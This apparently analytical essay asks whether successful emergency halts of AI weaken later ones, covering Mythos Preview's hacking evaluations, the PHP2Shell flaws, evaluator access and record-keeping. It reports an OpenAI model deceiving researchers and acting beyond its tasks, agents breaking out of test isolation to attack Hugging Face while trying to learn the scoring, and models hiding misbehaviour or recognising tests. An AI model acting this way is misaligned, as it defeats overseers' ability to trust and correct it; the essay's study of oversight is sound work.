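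The AI Security Institute, a British government body, was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from its predecessors, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the testers could not tell whether it could do much against a well-defended system, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

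Sceptics could also point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI launched it without the same precautions, and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an 11 June review of the public evidence, gives two reasons why this comparison is weaker than it looks. Some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, whereas Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Both models also did so well on many of the tests that the scores could hardly distinguish them.

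Epoch AI, a research group, treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as different skills, both of which an attacker needs. To measure exploitation, the group combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index. On that index, the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

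The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But these organisations had also suddenly started spending far more on looking for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of them, and the startup AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

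The software library curl offers a rough check on this because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one library, and among the most heavily inspected in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model had found no entirely new type of flaw.

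The ability was real, so the charge that Anthropic invented it is wrong. It is undecided whether the restriction averted attacks. The flaws that Glasswing's members repaired existed whether or not anyone would have used them. To show that the restriction averted harm, somebody would have to identify flaws that attackers with the model would have found and used before the usual repairs reached them, and nobody has counted those.

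On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This does not show that the caution in April had been unnecessary, because by June the partners had had two months to make repairs, and the safeguards were a new precaution. For the same reason, a few quiet months after June would not show whether Anthropic had been right. A better test would be a comparable model that anyone could download without safeguards while much of the world's software was still unrepaired, but that would be too dangerous to try.

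### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In 2024 security researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but nobody could turn them into an attack, so the bugs were left unfixed. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew about the problem. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to use flaws in PHP to take over the machines running it, an attack that became known as PHP2Shell.

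A small group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a repair, which changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how the secrecy then broke down. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began appearing on forums with a severity score of 10 out of 10, although the true score was 9.2. Then Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack.

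PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October. According to Scribner's *Black October* (2026), governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws before others could install the patches.

The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Four days later, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that there was still no known public report of a successful attack on a real target. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on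 decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks, a large security firm, had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws and then withdrawn the claim.

People were arguing about the prevention paradox within a week. Troy Hunt, who runs a website that tells people whether their data has leaked, denied that the precautions explained the calm. In *Weekly Update 527* (Hunt, 2026), he pointed out that the internet is full of abandoned sites that nobody had patched, and that attackers would have hit them if the flaws had been easy to use. Zack Whittaker, who writes a security newsletter and had expected mass attacks himself, gave more credit to the precautions. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026), he argues that the secrecy worked, because the biggest hosting companies got the fix before most attackers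 got the details.

Hunt has the better explanation of the first week. The abandoned sites he cites are an unusually large unprotected comparison group, much larger than Italy was for the year 2000 bug. According to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026), nearly 30 million servers were still unpatched two weeks after the patches came out. If criminals had a reliable attack, it is hard to believe they would have left that many open targets alone. Whittaker largely agrees, since he also says everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

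But the abandoned sites had some protection too, because most attackers didn't know to look for the flaws while they were secret. The comparison also shows only that few attackers had a reliable method in October, and attackers could still develop one. SC Media UK quotes an expert's account of a working attack that the security firm Trail of Bits has kept private. The firm's chief executive describes the attack as effective against ordinary, well-configured servers. If that is accurate, the flaws are more dangerous than they seemed in the first week.

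Some of the calm was also due to a delay in the news, and anyone who declared a false alarm on 26 October did so two days before a breach was reported. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attempts had begun on 17 October, so somebody had either stolen the details of the flaws or discovered them independently. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had gone after targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the number of machines at 25 and describes a suspected China-linked attacker who had help from AI.

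The flaws were real and did some harm. The warning of an immediate wave of mass attacks was wrong about October, mostly because the attack was harder than people had feared. Millions of servers are still open, so the threat may only be postponed. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. It could easily have been a real emergency that some people described hysterically, because a leaked score of 10 out of 10 and an accidental video made it hard to stay calm.

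### A model that nobody could use, and a break-in that happened

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected it to work much better than its predecessor without human help.

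The fact that GPT-6.1 Astra has not harmed the public doesn't show whether it is safe, because nobody outside the company can use it. The public would see no harm whether the model was dangerous or not. In the earlier arithmetic, *q* is 100%, so somebody who thought the danger 50% likely in September should still think so in December. An emergency halt that came early enough would also leave the public unable to tell whether the danger had been real.

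The useful evidence is in OpenAI's test records. The decision to give up the launch is also some evidence of danger, because it was expensive and so is harder to dismiss as publicity than the GPT-2 announcement. But a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI might have had commercial reasons to drop it even if it was harmless. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had launched the dropped model, since OpenAI presumably released Astra because it had done better in such tests.

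This case is also undecided, though it should be easier to settle than the question of what Sadat intended in May 1973. If OpenAI has kept a copy of the model, outside testers could run it in isolation and publish how often it deceives people, just as engineers could test an unrepaired copy of a program for date faults. Those tests would show whether the behaviour was real, but not how much damage it would have done among millions of users.

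In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

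METR could reach conclusions about numbers and even motives because the agents had left records of what they did. People still disagree about who was to blame. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. But nobody can reasonably say that the danger was imaginary. If a nervous engineer had cancelled the test the day before, Hugging Face would not have been attacked, METR would have had nothing to investigate, and the engineer might have had to explain to a manager why they had cancelled an expensive test when the agents had done nothing wrong.

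OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", meaning an incident that raises concern about worse to come but is not itself an irreversible catastrophe. The break-in is strong evidence that agents can escape a test and cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take control from people, because trying to learn how a test is scored is a much smaller goal. The ozone hole was similarly limited evidence, because people could not tell from it how much worse the damage would get.

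### Do AI safety advocates cry wolf?

At a *New York Times* conference in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. People were starting to discount their predictions, he said, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The investor Sarah Guo added that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too. Her comparison is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers insane, but it is hard to find any serious expert who thought that railways would wipe out humanity.

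A careful critic can argue much more convincingly that the prevention paradox does not excuse most of the AI warnings. Companies released one model after another to the public, sometimes as files that anyone could download and nobody could recall, and no precaution was in place that could have stopped a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe should therefore count fully against those warnings, just as the absence of a swine flu outbreak in the summer of 1976 counts against the warnings about that virus.

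Advocates have also asked for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed a category for models that might threaten human existence if their goals went seriously wrong. It wanted developers to pause or withdraw any model in the category that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". The category covered models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, a threshold Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. People had been downloading Llama 2 since that summer without any sign of catastrophe.

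Finally, the critic objects that the warnings seldom come with a date. If advocates respond to each harmless model by saying the danger lies in the next one, nothing that happens can prove them wrong. The critic also argues that companies get attention by describing their own products as frightening, as some suspected with both GPT-2 and Mythos Preview.

Defenders reply that most of the quoted warnings did not make the predictions critics attribute to them. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models did not claim that existing models were about to cause a catastrophe. Neither did the one-sentence statement that May in which hundreds of experts compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology whom critics often accuse of crying wolf, predicted in 2023 that AI would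 become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail until 2043.

The warnings about Mythos Preview were similarly limited. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi thought its hacking abilities had become "quite scary" but did not think the same of its other abilities, though he couldn't be sure. People can also ask for a rule without predicting a disaster, just as a town can require smoke alarms in every new house without expecting every new house to burn down.

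This reply is mostly right about the famous warnings, but its strength depends on how likely the advocates thought a catastrophe was. Suppose someone had estimated that each of ten models had the same chance of causing a catastrophe, and all ten were then released without any precaution that could have prevented one.

| Chance of catastrophe claimed for each model | Chance that all ten would be harmless anyway |
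|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 1% | 90% |

Ten harmless releases nearly refute an estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe per release, and they count against an estimate of 20%. They barely count against an estimate of 1%, which would still justify considerable caution. This calculation favors the critics by treating the models as independent, when ten similar models are closer to one test than to ten. Later models are also more capable than the ones that proved harmless, and by July 2026 agents could do things far beyond GPT-2's abilities, so the older models' record is only a partial guide.

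However, few advocates gave a figure for each model, so most of them cannot be scored. The complaint about dates is therefore the strongest part of the charge. The reply about later systems strengthens that complaint, because a warning that is always about later systems can never be checked. Advocates could deal with this by saying in advance which abilities worry them, by when they expect those abilities to appear, and what results would make them less worried. Those who did would sometimes be wrong in public, and critics would then have an actual false alarm to cite.

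The Future Society's threshold belongs on the critics' list. Although it was a proposal rather than a prediction, it set its most alarming category low enough to include a model people were already using, which gave readers who noticed good reason to take the next threshold less seriously. GPT-2 also belongs on the list, with a note about what OpenAI actually feared. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra don't belong there yet, because nobody has shown that either would have been harmless.

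## Would a successful emergency halt of AI weaken the next one?

An emergency halt is an urgent order to stop running, training or releasing an AI system because people think it is dangerous. If the order comes in time, no harm follows, and anyone who doubted the danger can point to the calm. A few successful halts might therefore use up the support that a later and more important one would need. The argument has five steps:

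1. Everybody can see what a halt costs. Customers lose a service, engineers lose weeks of work, and rivals may catch up.
2. If the halt works, nobody sees the harm it prevented.
3. The evidence of danger is technical, and the company keeps part of it secret.
4. The people who paid for the halt have reason to call it an error.
5. The next halt needs those people's consent, and they are now less willing to give it.

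Nobody has tested the whole argument, because there has been no series of emergency AI halts to study. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Neither is quite an emergency halt, and both are too recent to show how people will respond to the next one.

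The claim about secrecy is well supported. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let evaluators study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to keep that information from other AI developers, but an investor who had just lost money to a halt would have to take such evidence on trust. Even if the investor saw it, it might not settle the matter, since METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

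Whether the claim about blame holds depends on who ordered the halt. A company that stops its own model bears the cost, so it has good reason to defend the decision, as the managers who paid for year 2000 repairs did. If a government orders the halt, the company bears the cost but the government has to defend the decision, so the claim holds as stated. A halt that covers several companies is probably the most fragile, because if one company refuses to take part, all the others have a reason to resume.

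### Three alarms

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a halt does 1 unit of harm and the catastrophe it would prevent does 20. A halt is then worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The officials and executives who have to agree start with a 40% belief that alarms of this kind are real. The expected harm from carrying on is therefore 0.4 × 20 = 8 units, so they agree to the first halt, and no catastrophe occurs.

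Some of them ignore the halt's effect. They think a quiet outcome is ten times likelier if there was no threat, so they divide the odds by ten:

at the start: 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67

after one quiet halt: 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067, or a belief of about 6%

after two quiet halts: 0.067 × 0.1 = 0.0067, or a belief of about 0.7%

Others remember that things would probably have stayed quiet after the halt whether or not the threat was real. So they multiply the odds that it was real by 0.95, as the homeowner who trusted the insulation did.

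| Quiet halts so far | Belief of those who ignore the halt's effect | Belief of those who allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| One | 6% | 39% |
| Two | 0.7% | 38% |

The people who ignore the halt's effect only just agree to the second halt and refuse the third. They calculate that a third halt would mean losing 1 to prevent an expected loss of 0.13, while the other group puts that expected loss at about 7.5.

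If the catastrophe were fifty times as bad, people who ignore a halt's effect would agree to only one more halt. With a harm of 1,000 instead of 20, a halt would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.1%. These people would agree to a third halt but refuse a fourth, because by then their estimate of that chance would have fallen to 0.07%.

The example treats all the alarms as evidence on a single question, which makes sense if the same test or team raised them all. If a different test raises the third alarm, about a different danger, people can infer much less about it from the first two.

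Real people probably don't lose faith in warnings this fast. In the British weather game, a history of false alarms reduced the amount players offered for protection by only 8%. But a few executives and officials would decide whether to call a halt, and one quiet spring was enough to make Israel's generals defer to the man who had discounted the threat.

Air travel provides a case of one halt following another. In April 2010 ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over Europe, and authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for about six days because ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights and complained that authorities had overreacted. Within a week, European regulators had begun replacing a near-total ban on flying through ash with limits on the amount allowed. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May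 2011, airlines cancelled only about 900 flights.

The second halt was far smaller, as one would expect from the argument, but for good reasons. Grímsvötn's ash was coarser and fell out of the air sooner, and a limit on ash concentration is a better rule than a blanket ban. The episode shows that people who lose money from a halt can get the rules changed quickly, but not that the changes left the next halt too weak.

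### What the argument leaves out

If an AI system had visibly started to misbehave before it was halted, the episode counts as a near miss. In experiments by Tinsley and her colleagues, people became more careful when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened. So the argument that a successful halt weakens the next one applies best to a halt called before anything has visibly gone wrong. An engineer who waits for a clearer sign takes a bigger risk, but will find the halt easier to defend afterwards.

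An AI system is also easier to examine afterwards than a cancelled attack, because the company may still have the system's logs and a copy of the model to run again.

Some halts really will be false alarms, and those should lower trust, but a false alarm alone is not a good reason to refuse the next halt. In the example, halts would still be worthwhile if nine out of ten alarms were false, because a 10% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 2. People who have just been through a useless halt may find that hard to accept.

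The prevention paradox can also protect a bad alarm from criticism. The people in the example who allow for the halt's effect reason correctly, and they would need about 50 quiet halts before they refused one. If every alarm had been false, they would have wasted as much money on those halts as two and a half catastrophes would cost. They can't tell from quiet outcomes that they are wasting their money, so they need another kind of evidence.

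### Do warning shots change policy?

Many people who worry about AI hope that a smaller incident will build support for precautions before a catastrophe. If such incidents reliably did this, the loss of trust after a halt with no visible disaster would matter less, because the next incident would restore it.

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that warning shots make people take a danger seriously. He argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation, because by definition the event has done no serious harm. His example is the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, which called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. One person could see a warning where another saw a minor bug that Microsoft could patch, and people found the threats funny because Sydney had no means of carrying them out. Somebody who promises to take the danger seriously after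 a warning shot is therefore promising only to respond to an event they already find convincing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the race to build superhuman AI, reach a similar view in *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that AI systems had already tried to escape, but people dismissed this because it happened only occasionally and in contrived laboratory tests. They also expect any disaster that people survive to come from a fairly weak system, and think companies could use it to argue for building more AI. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, a company could say that the world now needed a better AI to defend against pandemics.

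Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that it did should have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but most of that research continued. Their other precedent is the attacks of September 11, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a disaster helps people who have a plan ready, so anyone who wants a particular response should prepare it beforehand.

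Committed sceptics may be especially hard to move. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The sceptics' estimates implied that even a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise the probability they gave to a catastrophe only from about 0.10% to 0.25%. But people's forecasts of their own future opinions are weak evidence, and most officials who would have to approve a halt probably have less settled views.

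The months after the Hugging Face break-in provide better evidence, which counts partly against the pessimists. Although nobody died, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training and promised to let in outside evaluators, and METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and added that it "might be the last one we get".

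But the companies' steps were voluntary, and at least one company soon did less than it had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The arrangements OpenAI announced in November were much narrower. Practical difficulties may explain some of the difference, since access to a company's secrets takes time to arrange, but it would also be expected if alarm was fading.

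Gwern is right that the meaning of an incident isn't self-evident, but the quality of the evidence also seems to matter. Sydney left screenshots and jokes, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face left detailed records for METR to study. A halt is harder to interpret than either because even less has happened, so anyone who wants people to believe afterwards that the danger was real has to arrange in advance for evidence to be collected.

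### Saying beforehand what would count

The easiest measure is for whoever calls a halt to state immediately what result would show that the alarm was false. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2.

The statement has to be precise. A company might say that it will run a copy of the halted model 1,000 times in isolation and withdraw the alarm if the model never tries to get out. If there are no attempts, the true rate is very probably below 3 in 1,000, but a model used a million times a day could still make up to 3,000 attempts daily. So the company should also say, before it sees the results, what rate it would accept.

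Existing AI safety claims are seldom this exact. Cotra complains that they are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Even a threshold that a company set in advance can be open to argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. If two well-informed groups can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, angry customers and competitors are unlikely to.

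### Keeping the records and running the model again

Aviation has the best precedent for preserving evidence. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. Yudkowsky and Soares credit exhaustive crash investigations with helping to keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. The National Transportation Safety Board, which leads these investigations in the United States, can compel companies to hand over evidence. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no rules of its own to defend.

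Unlike a crash, however, a successful halt leaves no wreckage. The closer precedent is the confidential system NASA has run since 1976 for American pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses and other hazards. It shows that an industry can systematically collect evidence about accidents that didn't happen.

For AI, the records would include transcripts of what the system did, its instructions and tools, and copies of the model. A company should also keep copies from earlier stages of training, because the final copy may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

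Unlike a flight recorder's data, the records also need protection from the system they describe. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. Later that month it reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which two researchers found several new weaknesses.

With good records and a surviving copy of the model, investigators can try to repeat the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run all the models involved, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR also wants them to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can do this well. They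 write that NASA's engineers traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to a probable wiring fault, while AI companies simply retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less.

But investigators may not need to know the cause to show that an alarm was real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rerun reproduces the dangerous behaviour after 80% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. Reproducing the behaviour multiplies the odds of a real threat by eight. The people whose estimate fell to 6% after one quiet halt would return to about 35%. If a rerun also reproduced the behaviour after the second halt, their estimate would be about 30% and they would agree to the third.

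Reruns would also expose false alarms. A failed rerun multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. Among people who allow for the halt's effect, the estimate would drop from 39% to 12% after one failed rerun and to about 3% after two. They would then refuse the third halt, instead of accepting about 50 halts.

A model may, however, recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Apollo Research lists this awareness among the weaknesses of testing only the finished model. If it is common, a rerun that does not reproduce the dangerous behaviour is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it appears from these numbers. Reruns are also riskiest for the systems that most need them, since the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. Engineers used reruns to prove date faults before the year 2000, but there seems to be no public example of outsiders doing the same with an AI model that a company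 had halted.

### Outside assessors and what they may publish

People who lost money to a halt have little reason to believe a company or regulator that investigates its own decision. An independent inquiry would be more convincing if it could see the evidence and publish its findings. The first such arrangements at AI companies date from late 2026.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence must stay private because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators are supposed to see this evidence on the public's behalf and share their reasoned conclusions.

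OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research has published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

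| Assessor | Team or length of stay | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can remove non-public information but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

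Transluce's last restriction would be a serious problem after an emergency halt. If a company stops a model before release, only the company has used it. Under these terms, Transluce could study the model and report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not tell the public what it found. The committee might then be convinced that the halt was right while everyone outside still thought it was a mistake.

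Access to staff is limited too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's rule that it can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

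A right to publish does not guarantee that investigators can publish much of their evidence. In October, older terms let Anthropic veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but Anthropic removed nothing. In November, under the newer terms, it removed most of METR's best evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research. The most likely reason is that the October reviewers had seen only an internal report, while the November team had seen far more that a competitor would want. Deeper access gives investigators better grounds for their conclusions, but they may be able to publish a smaller share of their evidence.

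The assessors' best protection is the right to say what is missing. METR can disclose that Anthropic removed information and say whether METR's findings depended on it. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers can then at least tell whether a conclusion lacks evidence or rests on evidence that is secret. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge how good the evaluators are.

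Inquiries also have to be quick, because people make up their minds within days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached their findings about the Hugging Face attack after a total of six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR thinks that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

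The biggest difference from aviation is that AI investigators need the company's invitation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, praised its authors but said it wasn't truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The criticism is fair, since a company could stop inviting investigators who embarrassed it, whereas an airline can't choose who investigates its crashes. Legal powers like those of crash investigators would fix this. They have a long record in aviation, but nobody has yet tried them on a halted AI system.

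### Admitting a false alarm

Whoever calls a halt has to be willing to say afterwards if it was unnecessary. If an agency would declare every halt justified whatever the inquiry found, its verdict doesn't help anyone tell a real threat from a false alarm, and people have good reason to ignore it. An agency that has publicly admitted two false alarms is more likely to be believed when it says a third alarm was real.

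Califano set some precedent for this when he commissioned the critical study of the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, but he had not ordered the vaccinations himself. Officials find it much harder to commission such a study of their own decision, and no one has measured whether admitting a false alarm about AI would preserve trust or only give opponents something to quote.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, giving a probability increased trust. Giving one when a halt begins might also make it easier to admit later that investigators found no serious danger. An official who announces a halt because of a 40% chance of serious danger has also said there is a 60% chance of finding none. If investigators then find none, the official can say so without having to explain away a prediction of disaster.
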